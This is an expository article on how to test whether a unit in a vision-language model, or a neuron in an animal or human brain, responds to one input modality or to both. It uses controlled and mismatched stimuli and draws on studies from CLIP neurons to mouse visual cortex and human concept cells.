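# Testing whether a neural network unit responds to only one input modality, using controlled stimuli

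## What it means for a unit to respond to one modality

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes both images and text as input. To learn how such a network works, researchers often pick one small component and look for the inputs that activate it. Occasionally, a component is active both for a picture of a thing and for the word for it. The component may represent the thing itself, whether it is shown or named, but it may also depend on the picture alone, the word alone, or something that tends to accompany both. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities with an experiment that controls the image and text separately and sometimes makes them conflict, but not by collecting more examples of the same kind.

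Physiologists developed this kind of experiment for single neurons in animals and people. They use "modality" to mean a sense, such as sight or hearing. For a vision-language model, it usually means image or text, but this definition is less clear than it sounds.

### Units and activations

A unit is a scalar inside the network, and its value for a given input is called its activation. In most studies the unit is a neuron in a layer. In the simplest case, a neuron's activation is a = σ(w · x), where x is the vector of numbers from the layer below, w holds the neuron's weights, and σ is a fixed function that mostly keeps large weighted sums and flattens negative ones. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, recorded these activations in the feed-forward layers of LLaVA 1.5, an open model with 32 blocks of 11,008 such neurons each, or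 352,256 in all. Some researchers instead use a sparse feature as the unit, which is a direction in activation space that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, finds by learning to rebuild the activations from a few active components.

Text enters these models as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own position in a sequence. A neuron in a language model therefore has a separate activation at each position. Reporting a single activation for a picture requires a rule, such as taking the highest value at any position, the average, or the value at the last token. Different rules can lead to different conclusions about the same unit.

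### Two ways of taking in a picture and a sentence

OpenAI's CLIP processes images and text separately until the end. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes an image encoder that turns the picture into one vector and a text encoder that turns the caption into another. A linear projection maps each vector into a shared space, where the model compares them by cosine similarity, I · T / (|I||T|), which is high when the image vector I and the text vector T point the same way. Training raises the similarity of the N real image-text pairs in each batch and lowers that of the N² − N wrong pairings. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs from the internet, with N set to 32,768.

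A caption can't change the activation of a neuron in CLIP's image encoder, because the encoder never receives the caption. This follows from CLIP's design, so it doesn't require an experiment.

The other design puts image and text tokens into one stream. In LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a CLIP image encoder first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors Z. A learned matrix W then converts each of these into a vector of the same length as a word embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a word inside a language model). The resulting image tokens, H = W · Z, enter the language model together with the tokens of the user's question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in a later family of models, Qwen 2.5 VL, where the patch vectors pass through a small merging network and then sit in the language model's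 context like any other token embeddings.

An image can produce many tokens. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, and pooling reduces these to 256 tokens in the prompt. Some newer models have no separate encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) tests a version modeled on Fuyu and Gemma 4, in which a linear projection turns each 14 × 14 patch of raw pixels directly into a token.

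In the single-stream design, a neuron in the language model can depend on the picture, the text, or both, and the wiring doesn't show which. The position where the neuron is active doesn't show this either, because each position draws on earlier ones through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. If the image comes first and a neuron is active at the word "doughnuts" later in the sequence, the cause may be the word, information about the picture that attention has carried to that position, or both.

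### Input channel and format

A stimulus's input channel is the route by which it enters the model. A photograph of a sign with the word "spider" on it and a typed prompt containing "spider" both contain text in the everyday sense, but the sign enters as pixels and the typed word as text tokens. A stimulus's format is how it renders a concept within one channel. A photograph of a spider, a pencil drawing of one and the written word on the sign are three formats in the pixel channel.

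"This unit responds to text" can therefore mean that it responds to written words in pictures or that it responds to text tokens, and the two claims need different experiments. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) called units in CLIP's image encoder "multimodal neurons" if they respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and images of its name, such as one for spiders and Spider-Man. They explain in a note that responding to text means the model "reading" text in images. They add that the link to CLIP's text encoder might count as an additional form of multimodality, perhaps comparable to a human neuron's response to hearing a word rather than seeing it.

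Later summaries of the CLIP work tend to omit that every stimulus, including the text, was presented as an image. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) credits that work with showing that individual neurons fire for the same concept "whether it appears as an image or as text". This is correct if it refers to the format of the stimulus, but a reader who knows only the single-stream models will probably think it refers to separate input channels, which would be false.

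A modality-selective unit is one whose activation depends on a concept in one input channel and not in the other. A cross-modal unit is one whose activation depends on the same concept in each of two channels. By these definitions, no neuron in CLIP's image encoder is cross-modal, however many formats it responds to, because the encoder receives only images. This doesn't weaken the finding, since a unit that responds alike to a drawing and a written name has discarded nearly all information about how the two look. In a single-stream model, a unit can be cross-modal and still respond to only one format. For example, it might respond to an animal's name both on a sign in an image and in typed text, but not to a picture of the animal. The concept it responds to in both channels is then the spelling of the word, not the animal.

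### What a unit might be doing

Suppose a unit in a single-stream model is strongly active when the model receives a picture of a violin with the caption "violin". At least five claims about what the unit responds to are consistent with this observation.

The unit may respond only to the image or only to the caption. It may respond to either one, so that a violin in the image or the caption is enough and having one in both adds nothing. It may add the two, so that each contributes and the pair produces the largest activation. Or it may respond only when the two agree, which could mean that it needs a violin in both or that it is active whenever the image and caption match, whatever they show.

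We can use each claim to predict what happens when the experimenter swaps in a drum. An image-text pair is congruent if both parts show the same concept and incongruent if they show different concepts.

| Claim about the unit | Violin picture, "violin" | Violin picture, "drum" | Drum picture, "violin" | Drum picture, "drum" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the image only | high | high | low | low |
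| Follows the text only | high | low | high | low |
| Responds to either one | high | high | high | low |
| Adds the two | high | middling | middling | low |
| Needs a violin in both | high | low | low | low |
| Needs any match | high | low | low | high |

Matching pairs test only the predictions in the first and last columns, where the first five rows are identical. A researcher who shows the model ten thousand violins and ten thousand drums, all with correct captions, will get a very precise estimate of the difference in the unit's response to the two instruments, but will learn nothing about which of the five claims is true. Matching pairs can distinguish only the unit that responds to any match, because it is as active for drums as for violins.

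The two middle columns are the most informative, and experimenters describe the results there with two terms. A main effect is the change in activation when the concept in one channel changes, averaged over what the other channel shows. An interaction is the part of the response to a pair that the sum of the two separate effects doesn't account for. A unit that adds its inputs has two main effects and no interaction. A unit that responds to either input responds less to the violin pair than the sum predicts, and a unit that needs both responds more.

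Showing the picture without its caption, and the caption without its picture, also separates the claims in principle, but it introduces a confound. A confound is something that varies along with the modality or concept under test and could cause the response in its place. Removing a violin picture from a Gemma 3 prompt also removes 256 tokens, and the activation may change because of the missing tokens. Matching pairs contain many confounds too. Pictures of violins often also show bows and musicians, and their captions often include the word "playing".

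### Why a list of top inputs doesn't help

The usual first step with an unfamiliar unit is to run a large dataset through the model and look at the inputs that activate the unit most. For the violin unit, the dataset would typically consist of photographs with captions that describe them, so it would contain no incongruent pairs. Whichever of the first five claims is true, the top inputs would be pictures of violins with "violin" in the text.

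Xu and colleagues worked from such a list. For each neuron, they took the 50 samples with the highest activations from about 23,000 images paired with detailed descriptions. They then classified the neuron as visual, text or multi-modal based on whether image tokens, text tokens or both were strongly active in those samples. This is better than reading the list by eye because it uses the position of the activity, but it doesn't solve the attention problem. A neuron that is active at the patches with doughnuts and again at the word "doughnuts" counts as multi-modal, even though it might not be active at the word if the picture showed something else.

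Adding incongruent pairs to the dataset would improve the list, but its top entries still wouldn't distinguish a unit that adds its inputs from a unit that needs a violin in both channels. Both are most active for the violin picture with the violin caption, so their lists would differ only further down, where people rarely look. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports a similar problem in an image classifier with a known bias. Examples from the middle of the activation range showed the bias, but the highest-activating examples did not.

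The choice of dataset also matters. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the top ten sentences for 25 neurons in BERT, a text-only language model. One neuron's top sentences were about the meaning of songs in a set of Quora questions, historical events in a set drawn from Wikipedia, and people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases in a set of novels. Across four datasets, they counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. When they replaced the neuron with a random direction in the same space, both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the lists, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for randomly drawn sentences. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore easy to get, even from a random direction. Since one neuron can look like three different concepts within text alone, a list from a single set of captioned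 photographs is weak evidence about how a unit responds to two channels.

### What researchers do with the answer

The most immediate use is labeling neurons. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a few of a neuron's top samples and had it write a one-sentence explanation. They then scored the explanation by how well activations predicted from it correlated with the real ones. For multi-modal neurons the average score was 0.235, which is low. But the test samples were again images with matching descriptions, so even a high score wouldn't show which modality the neuron responds to. The explanation "things related to airplanes" predicts the same activity whether the neuron responds to the picture or the word.

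A label that includes the channel and the format also lets researchers predict failures. OpenAI's 2021 account of the CLIP neurons describes a "finance" unit that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$" in an image. The researchers got the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this unit. Someone who knew only that the unit was "about money" would have had little reason to try that. For a single-stream model, the corresponding question is which input determines the output when the picture and the prompt disagree. Activations alone aren't enough to answer this, because the model's output may not depend on the unit at all. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to ablate the unit, which means setting its output to zero or to its average, and see what changes.

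Mistakes about a unit's modality have visible effects in knowledge editing, which replaces a fact in a trained model by changing a small part of its parameters. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, found that an edited model may give the new answer when a question comes with a picture but return to the old one when the same question comes as text alone. To see why, they ranked neurons by how strongly each pushed the model toward the target word at the last token, using three versions of a question: text that names the entity, a picture with text that doesn't name it ("the person in the image"), and a picture with text that does. In InstructBLIP, the overlap between the first two versions was 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. The overlap between the two versions with a picture was about 0.93. Fu and colleagues conclude that the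 model keeps knowledge of one entity in separate pathways for each modality, and their method edits both sets of neurons.

The failure is real, and editing both sets is a sensible response to it. But the three questions don't fully support the conclusion about pathways. The two versions that overlap both contain a picture, and none of the three combines the entity's name with a picture of something else. So the "visual" neurons may be those that respond to this entity in an image, or those that matter whenever the prompt contains any image. The difference may not matter much to someone who only wants the new fact to hold with and without a picture. Testing the missing incongruent pair, the name with a picture of something else, would determine which of the two the neurons respond to.

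## How physiologists test one neuron with two senses, from the 1980s to 2026

To find out whether a neuron depends on sight, sound or both, physiologists present a light and a sound separately and then together. In each case they count the neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other neurons.

### The superior colliculus recordings

The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, helps turn the eyes, ears and head toward things. It receives input from sight, hearing and touch, and about half of the neurons in its intermediate layers respond to more than one of these senses. Meredith and Stein (1986), in *Visual, auditory, and somatosensory convergence on cells in superior colliculus*, compared each neuron's response to a combination of stimuli with its response to each stimulus alone. This extended their 1983 work on anesthetized cats.

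The comparison is informative only if the experimenter controls where the stimuli are. A neuron has a receptive field for each sense that excites it. This field is the region of space where a stimulus makes the neuron fire. When the light falls inside the visual receptive field but the sound comes from outside the auditory one, the pair usually evokes no more spikes than the light alone, and sometimes fewer.

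Timing matters too, because hearing is faster than sight. In awake cats, neurons in the superior colliculus first fire about 18 milliseconds after a sound and 58 milliseconds after a light, so experimenters often delay the sound to compensate. Meredith, Nemitz and Stein (1987), in *Determinants of multisensory integration in superior colliculus neurons. I. Temporal factors*, varied the gap between stimuli and found that the same pair could raise a neuron's response at one gap and lower it at a longer one. If a neuron shows no effect of the second sense, the stimuli may have been in the wrong place or presented at the wrong time.

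With both under control, Meredith and Stein found that combining stimuli changed the activity of many neurons in the deep layers. Some showed response enhancement, a significant increase in spikes, and others showed response depression, a significant decrease. The change was more often multiplicative than additive. Percentage enhancement was generally largest when the separate stimuli evoked the weakest responses, a pattern now called inverse effectiveness. Most of these neurons also sent fibers toward the motor areas of the brainstem and spinal cord, so the changes could affect how the animal moves.

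### Enhancement, additivity and the baseline

Let A, V and AV be the average number of spikes that a neuron fires to the sound, the light and the pair. The enhancement index compares the pair with the better of the two single stimuli:

100 × (AV − max(A, V)) / max(A, V)

The additivity contrast compares the pair with the two single responses added together:

AV − A − V + baseline

The baseline is the average number of spikes in an equally long period with no stimulus. This contrast is the interaction from the violin example, applied to an experiment where each stimulus is either present or absent.

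Suppose A = 2, V = 4, AV = 9 and the baseline is 1. The enhancement index is 100 × (9 − 4) / 4 = 125%, and the additivity contrast is 9 − 2 − 4 + 1 = +4. Without the baseline term, the contrast would be only +3, because the neuron fires one spike on average without any stimulus, and A + V includes that spike twice while AV includes it once. The sound adds 1 spike to the baseline and the light adds 3, so a neuron that simply adds its inputs should fire 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 spikes to the pair, rather than A + V = 6.

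The error is the same size for any value of AV, and it can change the classification of the neuron:

| AV | Enhancement index | Additivity contrast | Contrast without the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −25% | −2 | −3 |
| 4 | 0% | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | 25% | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 50% | +1 | 0 |
| 9 | 125% | +4 | +3 |

A neuron that fires 5 spikes to the pair is additive, but without correcting for the baseline it looks subadditive, meaning that the pair evokes less than the sum. A neuron that fires 6 is superadditive but looks additive. The error is much larger for neurons with a lot of spontaneous activity. If a neuron fires 10 spikes at baseline, 11 to A and 13 to V, an additive response to the pair is 14 spikes, which is 42% below the uncorrected sum of 24.

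Researchers often compute the additive prediction without subtracting the baseline. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (Ghosh and Butler, 2026) defines the prediction as A + V and expresses the difference between the combined response and this prediction as a percentage of the prediction. For the neuron in the example, this gives 50%, but subtracting the baseline from all three responses first gives 100%. The correction requires only one more condition, a trial with neither stimulus.

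The table also shows that enhancement doesn't imply an interaction. The additive neuron has an enhancement index of 25% because the pair evokes a larger response than the light alone. Percentages can also mislead because the index divides by the best single response. Examples in Meredith and Stein's 1983 paper ranged from −99% to +300%, but their 1986 examples went up to infinity, the value the formula gives when neither stimulus alone evokes a spike.

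### Neurons that one sense drives and the other modulates

Physiologists used to choose which neurons to study by stimulating each sense alone. If a neuron fired to both a light and a sound, they called it bimodal and tested it with the pair. If it fired only to the light, they called it visual and usually didn't test it further. But a sound can change a neuron's voltage without making it fire, and this effect shows only when something else, such as a light, brings the neuron to the point of firing.

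A neuron with a baseline of 1 spike might fire 1 spike to the sound, 4 to the light and 7 to both. The sound alone seems to have no effect, but it adds 3 spikes to the response to the light. Physiologists say the light drives this neuron and the sound modulates it.

Allman and Meredith (2007), in *Multisensory Processing in "Unimodal" Neurons*, described hidden auditory effects in the cat's visual cortex. Allman, Keniston and Meredith (2009), in *Not Just for Bimodal Neurons Anymore*, tested neurons in a visual area of the cat's cortex without first selecting the bimodal ones. Meredith and Allman (2009), in *Subthreshold multisensory processing in cat auditory cortex*, looked for similar hidden effects from other senses in the auditory cortex. Allman and colleagues suggest that the modulated neurons may lie on a continuum from neurons affected by one sense to neurons that two senses can drive,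 rather than forming a separate class.

Recordings from rats suggest how many neurons the older procedure would miss. Chang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Auditory cortex learns to discriminate audiovisual cues through selective multisensory enhancement*, trained rats to go to one port for a 10 kHz tone, a vertical bar of light or both, and to another port for a 3 kHz tone, a horizontal bar or both. Of 559 neurons in the auditory cortex that responded to at least one of these, 192 responded differently to a tone when its matching bar accompanied it. Of those 192, 104 had no detectable response to the bars alone, so a search with single stimuli would have classified more than half of them as responding only to sound. Another 7 neurons responded only to a tone and bar together.

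A second stimulus can modulate a neuron's response without the neuron carrying information about that stimulus. *A Simple Power Law Governs Many Sensory Amplifications and Multisensory Enhancements* (2018) compares responses with and without an added stimulus in four sets of measurements, including the firing of visual neurons in anesthetized cats. In each set, the amplified response was almost entirely predictable from the unamplified one (r² of 0.989 or more). This is consistent with the added sound simply strengthening the neuron's response to what the cat sees, and any other sound might have done the same. To find out whether the neuron distinguishes between sounds, the experimenter has to use more than one.

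### Congruent and opposite neurons

A neuron driven by two senses may respond to something different in each. The best-known examples come from the dorsal medial superior temporal area of the monkey's cortex, where neurons respond to the animal's own motion. Information about this motion comes from optic flow, the movement of the image across the eye as the animal travels, and from the vestibular system in the inner ear, which senses acceleration. Researchers can separate the two by moving the monkey on a platform in the dark, or by keeping it still and showing it optic flow on a screen.

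A congruent neuron responds most to the same direction of travel whether the monkey sees the motion or feels it. The term refers to the neuron's matching preferences, not to whether it is receiving a congruent pair of stimuli. An opposite neuron responds most to opposite directions, such as leftward travel when the monkey sees it and rightward travel when the monkey feels it. Both kinds respond to sight and to bodily motion when each is tested alone, so a researcher who only checked for a response would group them together.

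When the monkey actually travels left or right, the two inputs to an opposite neuron work against each other. The neuron is most excited when vision indicates travel to the left while the monkey feels travel to the right, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. Recordings from ordinary movement would therefore suggest that this neuron is barely sensitive to direction, and only conflicting stimuli show how strongly each sense affects it.

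Angelaki, Gu and DeAngelis (2009), in *Multisensory integration*, review evidence that neurons with visual and vestibular inputs can account for how well animals combine the two cues. Animals do this close to optimally, giving more weight to the more reliable cue. Congruent neurons are the obvious candidates for this role, since both cues raise or lower their firing together. The role of opposite neurons is less clear, but a neuron that responds most when the cues conflict could help detect the conflict.

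The rats that Chang and colleagues trained seem to have learned something like congruence between a tone and a bar, which have no natural connection. Most of the neurons that distinguished the tones fired more to the 10 kHz tone. Among neurons that responded to both senses and also distinguished the bars, 48 preferred the vertical bar, which was paired with that tone, and 7 preferred the horizontal one. Neurons that responded only to the bars split almost evenly, 12 to 13. Adding the vertical bar raised responses to the 10 kHz tone in 114 neurons and lowered them in 36, while the counts for the other pair were 35 and 33. This difference between the pairs was absent in rats that were rewarded whatever they did.

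It isn't certain, however, what these neurons represent. The 10 kHz tone and the vertical bar both signaled the rat to go to the left port, on the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. A neuron that responds to both might therefore represent the pairing of tone and bar, the port, or the movement toward it. The task can't separate these possibilities because tone, bar and port always went together in training. One way to separate them would be to teach some rats to go left for the tone and right for the bar. Chang and colleagues mention the link to choice and note that more work is needed to show what the neurons contribute to choice.

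### One mechanism for more and less than the sum

A single mechanism, divisive normalization, may explain both superadditive and subadditive responses. It divides each neuron's activity by the combined activity of the population around it. Ghosh and Butler report that Ohshiro, Angelaki and DeAngelis showed in 2011 that this operation can account for inverse effectiveness and for the effects of stimulus location. The 2011 model also reproduced response patterns from the superior colliculus and two areas of the cortex.

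A simplified version shows how. Suppose that a neuron's response is

R = 100 × E² / (10² + P)

where E is the neuron's total input from the two senses, added together, and P is the average of E² across the population. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every neuron in the population receive the same input, so that P = E², and let the baseline be zero.

If a weak light and a weak sound each provide an input of 2, either one alone evokes a response of 100 × 4 / 104, or about 3.8. Together they provide an input of 4 and evoke a response of 100 × 16 / 116, or about 13.8. This is well above the sum of 7.7 because squaring makes the response grow faster than the input. If both stimuli are ten times as strong, each alone evokes a response of 80, and together they evoke 94. This is far below the sum of 160 because the population term also grows with the input and limits the response. The enhancement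 index falls from 259% to 18% only because the stimuli are stronger, with no change in the neuron itself.

The same equation can produce depression. Suppose that the strong light provides an input of 20 and that the sound comes from outside this neuron's receptive field. The sound gives the neuron no direct input, so E stays at 20, but it excites other neurons and raises P from 400 to 800. The neuron's response to the light then falls from 80 to 44. The label "superadditive" therefore describes the stimuli as much as the neuron, unless the experimenter has tested a range of intensities.

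### Whether a neuron has to exceed the sum

Researchers don't agree on a criterion for multisensory integration, and it is doubtful whether superadditivity is a good one. *Measuring multisensory integration* (2017) describes the traditional rule, which requires the two stimuli together to evoke significantly more spikes than the more effective stimulus alone. Other researchers count a response as enhanced only if it is superadditive, meaning that it exceeds the sum of the responses to each stimulus alone. The two rules are easy to confuse. Ghosh and Butler, for example, credit the sum-based percentage to Meredith and Stein's 1986 paper, although the enhancement index in that paper uses the larger single response.

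The argument for the stricter rule is that a neuron can pass the traditional one just by adding its inputs, without either input changing the effect of the other. But few neurons pass the stricter rule under natural conditions. In awake cats that had learned to look toward lights and sounds, only 14 of 80 neurons in the superior colliculus fired more to the pair than the sum of their responses to each stimulus alone. On average, the response to the pair was 19% below the sum, and no neuron showed the large enhancement seen in anesthetized animals. Weakening the stimuli and delaying the sound made little difference. Part of the shortfall could be an artifact, because the calculation used spike counts without accounting for baseline firing. But that can't explain why 30 of the 80 neurons fired less to the pair than to the better single stimulus.

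Results from other animals also depend on the stimuli used. *Integration of visual and whisker signals in rat superior colliculus* (2018) reports that responses to a light and a whisker vibration together were smaller than the sum of the separate responses. This result came from the strongest lights and vibrations in the experiment, though, and inverse effectiveness predicts such a shortfall for strong stimuli. *Multisensory integration enhances audiovisual responses in the Mauthner cell* (2024) describes a large fish neuron that receives auditory and visual input. Its responses were additive when the visual pathway was stimulated briefly and subadditive when it was stimulated for longer. The gain from combining the senses was larger when the separate inputs were weak, whether the combined response was compared with the larger separate response or with the sum of the two.

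Some neurons that respond to two senses don't pass even the weaker test. In *A comparison of multisensory features of two auditory cortical areas* (2022), more than 60% of the multisensory neurons showed no integrated response to the combined stimuli. The stimuli were inside the receptive fields and the experimenters had adjusted their timing, so poor placement or timing doesn't explain the result. The stimuli may have been too strong for the combination to increase the response further, or these neurons may respond to either sense without combining them.

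The stricter rule makes more sense for recordings that pool many neurons, such as electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through the scalp. If some neurons respond only to sound and others only to light, an electrode that picks up both groups will record more activity for the pair than for either stimulus alone, even though no neuron receives both inputs. *Can you feel what I am saying* (2026) tests whether vibrations on the skin that follow a speaker's voice help the brain track speech among other talkers. Tracking was stronger with sound and touch together than with either alone, but not significantly stronger than the sum of the two (p = 0.36), so the result doesn't show that the two signals interact.

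Even then, the answer can depend on how researchers analyze the recording. *Inverted encoding of neural responses to audiovisual stimuli reveals super-additive multisensory enhancement* (2026) reports no superadditivity in the ordinary EEG response to a light and a sound. But when the two were presented together, the pattern across electrodes distinguished left from right better than predicted by either of two estimates based on adding the separate responses.

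If a neuron responds more to a pair of stimuli from two senses than to either one alone, that is good evidence that both affect it, provided the experiment has ruled out other causes. Comparing the response to the pair with the sum of the two separate responses tests how the neuron combines its inputs. Counting a neuron as multisensory only if its response to the pair exceeds that sum (superadditivity) would exclude neurons that add their inputs, which are equally multisensory.

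### Sounds in the visual cortex of mice

The proviso about other causes proved important for the primary visual cortex, or V1, the main entry point for signals from the eyes into the cortex. Sounds evoke activity there in mice, and several groups had traced this activity to fibers from the auditory cortex. Silencing the auditory cortex could eliminate the effect of sounds on V1, and stimulating the fibers could imitate it, so V1 seemed to be partly an auditory area.

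Bimbard, Sit and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral origin of sound-evoked activity in mouse visual cortex*, suspected a different cause, the animals' own movement. Sounds make mice twitch, and movement strongly affects V1 even in silence. They separated the sound and video of 11 film clips and a blank one, then presented all 144 sound-video pairings four times each to eight head-fixed mice. Thin probes recorded hundreds of neurons while a camera filmed the animals.

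All but 12 of the combinations were mismatched, so the experimenters could separate the effects of sound and video. To find the main effect of each sound, they averaged the responses to it over all the videos that had accompanied it, then subtracted the overall average. The effect was small but real. From V1 activity on a single trial, they could identify the sound 18% of the time, compared with 8 or 9% by guessing. They could identify the video 95% of the time. On their own, these results would seem to show that V1 neurons respond to particular sounds.

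V1 represents images with many different combinations of active neurons, but during the sounds its neurons mostly became more or less active together. Bimbard and colleagues measured this with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns across neurons that account for most of the variation. A single pattern accounted for 53% of the variation related to sound, and each later one for much less. Its time course was similar across mice, and also similar in the hippocampal formation (r = 0.82), a region that receives little input from the auditory pathway.

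This is evidence against a detailed auditory signal in V1, but it isn't enough to implicate movement, because a signal from the auditory cortex that carried only loudness would also make the activity of many neurons rise and fall together. In three more mice, the researchers cut the fibers between the auditory and visual areas on one side of the brain and left the other side intact for comparison. They estimated that the cut reduced auditory input to the visual areas by a factor of 2.5 to 4.8, depending on the mouse. The effect of the sounds should have been much weaker on the cut side if those fibers carried it, but it was the same size on both sides. Sounds were also as easy to identify from activity on the cut side (27%) as on the intact side (24%).

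An earlier group had made the same cut and reached the opposite conclusion. They recorded from anesthetized mice within hours of the operation, mostly in the upper layers of the cortex, where sounds inhibited the neurons. Bimbard and colleagues recorded from awake mice days after the operation and mainly saw increases in firing. Both results could be right, because an anesthetized mouse barely moves, so any effect of sound on its visual cortex is less likely to come from movement.

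The direct evidence came from the films, which showed that each sound produced its own small movements, mostly whisker twitches, that were similar across trials and mice. Decoding the sound from these movements alone was correct 16% of the time, about as accurate as decoding it from V1 activity. The movements also preceded the V1 activity by about 28 milliseconds. Even without a stimulus, the main sound-related pattern of V1 activity correlated modestly with the animal's movements (0.29).

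To test whether movement was enough to explain the activity, the researchers fitted three models to the responses and used them to predict responses on other trials. One model used only the identity of the sound, another used only the animal's behavior (facial movements, eye movements and pupil size), and the third used both. The behavioral model did better than the sound model, and adding the identity of the sound did not significantly improve it (p = 0.25). The behavioral model also predicted part of the difference between trials with the same sound, because the mouse didn't move in exactly the same way each time. For videos, the identity of the video explained much of the activity, and behavior did not.

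With eight mice, the lack of a significant improvement doesn't rule out a small auditory contribution, and Bimbard and colleagues don't claim that it does. But their experiment does show a limit of the mismatched pairs. Mixing the sounds and videos proved that the sound, rather than the video, caused the activity. It couldn't show whether the sound did so directly or through the twitch, because the twitch always came with the sound, whichever video was playing.

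### What movement leaves unexplained

Movement does not explain every response to sound in V1. In *How 'visual' is the visual cortex*, Pennartz, Oude Lohuis and Olcese (2023) accept that it probably explains a large share of the earlier findings, but note that direct connections from the auditory cortex to V1 are well established. They also cite an experiment in which mice had to detect changes in sounds and images. Early responses in V1 came from the auditory cortex, alongside a larger component related to movement.

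Mazo, Baeta and Petreanu (2024), in *Auditory cortex conveys non-topographic sound localization signals to visual cortex*, studied what those connections carry. They recorded the fibers that reach V1 from the auditory cortex, rather than V1 neurons themselves. They placed each mouse in front of 39 loudspeakers at different positions. Many fibers responded more to some positions than to others, and the preferred position varied from fiber to fiber. A decoder could estimate the sound's position from the responses of a group of fibers.

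Movement does not explain this, because the mice moved no differently for sounds from different places. Sounds widened their pupils and set off facial movements, but both were the same for every loudspeaker, and the sound's position could not be determined from either. Even in sessions where the sounds caused no noticeable facial movement, the fibers' responses differed with the sound's position. For comparison, Mazo and colleagues recorded fibers that reach V1 from a neighboring visual area. Some of these also responded to sounds, but their responses were much the same wherever the sound came from and followed pupil size, as the movement account predicts.

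Auditory information therefore reaches V1, including information about where a sound came from. But the fibers carrying it weren't arranged to match V1's map of visual space, so a fiber that responded to sounds from the left could end among neurons that respond to lights on the right. When Mazo and colleagues recorded V1 neurons directly, they found that a sound raised the neurons' responses to a light by the same amount whether or not the sound and light came from the same place.

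Mazo and colleagues reasoned that the signal was unlikely to reflect movement, partly because movement has little effect on the auditory cortex, where the fibers start. Zimmer-Harwood, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Auditory Cortex Distinguishes between Spontaneous and Sound-Evoked Movements*, filmed the whiskers of mice while recording from that area and found that some of its neurons changed their activity when the whiskers twitched. This weakens that part of the argument. The measurements of pupils and faces at each loudspeaker are better evidence, and they don't depend on the assumption about the auditory cortex.

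The 2026 recordings also complicate the movement account. Tones at 80 decibels reliably made the mice twitch their whiskers, and tones as quiet as 50 decibels had a measurable effect. These twitches were nearly identical to spontaneous ones. Yet many neurons that changed their activity during a spontaneous twitch didn't respond, or responded differently, when a tone had triggered it. Some difference is expected in the auditory cortex, where the tone has effects of its own. But researchers can't assume that equal movements have equal effects on a neuron, which they would need to do to subtract the effect of twitches measured in silence from the response to a sound.

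Nobody has shown that the same is true of V1, and the 2023 recordings suggest the difference there is smaller. Bimbard and colleagues identified the patterns of V1 activity that accompanied movement when no stimulus was present. Four of these patterns accounted for 75% of the sound-related variation. The remaining quarter could come from the auditory cortex, from movements the camera missed, or from twitches that affect V1 differently when a sound triggers them. Comparing V1 activity during matched twitches with and without a sound would help separate these possibilities.

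## Pictures, written names and spoken names: concept cells, 2005 to 2026

Concept cells are neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. They respond to one person, place or thing in several formats or senses, such as photographs of an actress and her written and spoken name. Lights, tones and film clips can show that a neuron depends on two senses, but not that it responds to the same concept in both. Testing for a shared concept requires subjects who know both what things look like and what they are called, so the evidence comes from people.

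### Screening and testing

Researchers can record these neurons only in patients who already need electrodes in the brain. In about a quarter of people with epilepsy, drugs don't control the seizures. Surgery may help some of them, but the surgeon has to know where the seizures start, and sometimes the only way to find out is to implant electrodes for days or weeks. Researchers can record single neurons during this time, as Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014) describe in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*. Thin wires at the tips of the electrodes pick up spikes from nearby neurons, and software separates the neurons by the shapes of their spikes. Sorting the spikes matters because the most selective neurons fire rarely. On one wire, a neuron that responded to the Taj Mahal produced only 1% of the 17,439 spikes, and its response wasn't visible until the researchers had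 sorted them.

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients. In a screening session, they showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some of which they chose after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times for one second, and the patient pressed a key to report whether it contained a face. The researchers used the recordings to find the pictures that had activated a neuron. Later the same day, in a testing session of about half an hour, they showed three to eight different views of the person or thing in each of these pictures. In 18 of the 21 testing sessions, they also showed written names.

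The researchers counted spikes from 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared and took the median over the six presentations. They classed this as a response if the median was at least two spikes and more than five standard deviations above the neuron's average baseline. For the best-known neuron in the study, the baseline was 0.02 spikes and the five-standard-deviation threshold was 0.82, so the two-spike minimum was the stricter condition. This rule makes false positives rare but misses weak responses.

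Of 993 neurons, 132 responded to at least one picture. On average, each of these responded to 2.8% of the pictures shown. The counts here and in the later studies include clusters of neurons whose spikes the software couldn't separate.

A neuron that responds to one photograph of an actress may be responding to her or to her dress. To find out which, Quian Quiroga and colleagues computed the probability that a random picture of the person evoked more spikes than a random picture of anything else. A value of 0.5 means no preference, and 1 means every picture of the person evoked more spikes than every other picture. They computed the same value for 99 random sets of pictures and counted the neuron as invariant only if the real set had a higher value than all 99. In a session with 87 pictures, a neuron that responds to just one of seven photographs of an actress would probably fail this test,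 because about eight of the random sets would contain the same photograph and have equally high values.

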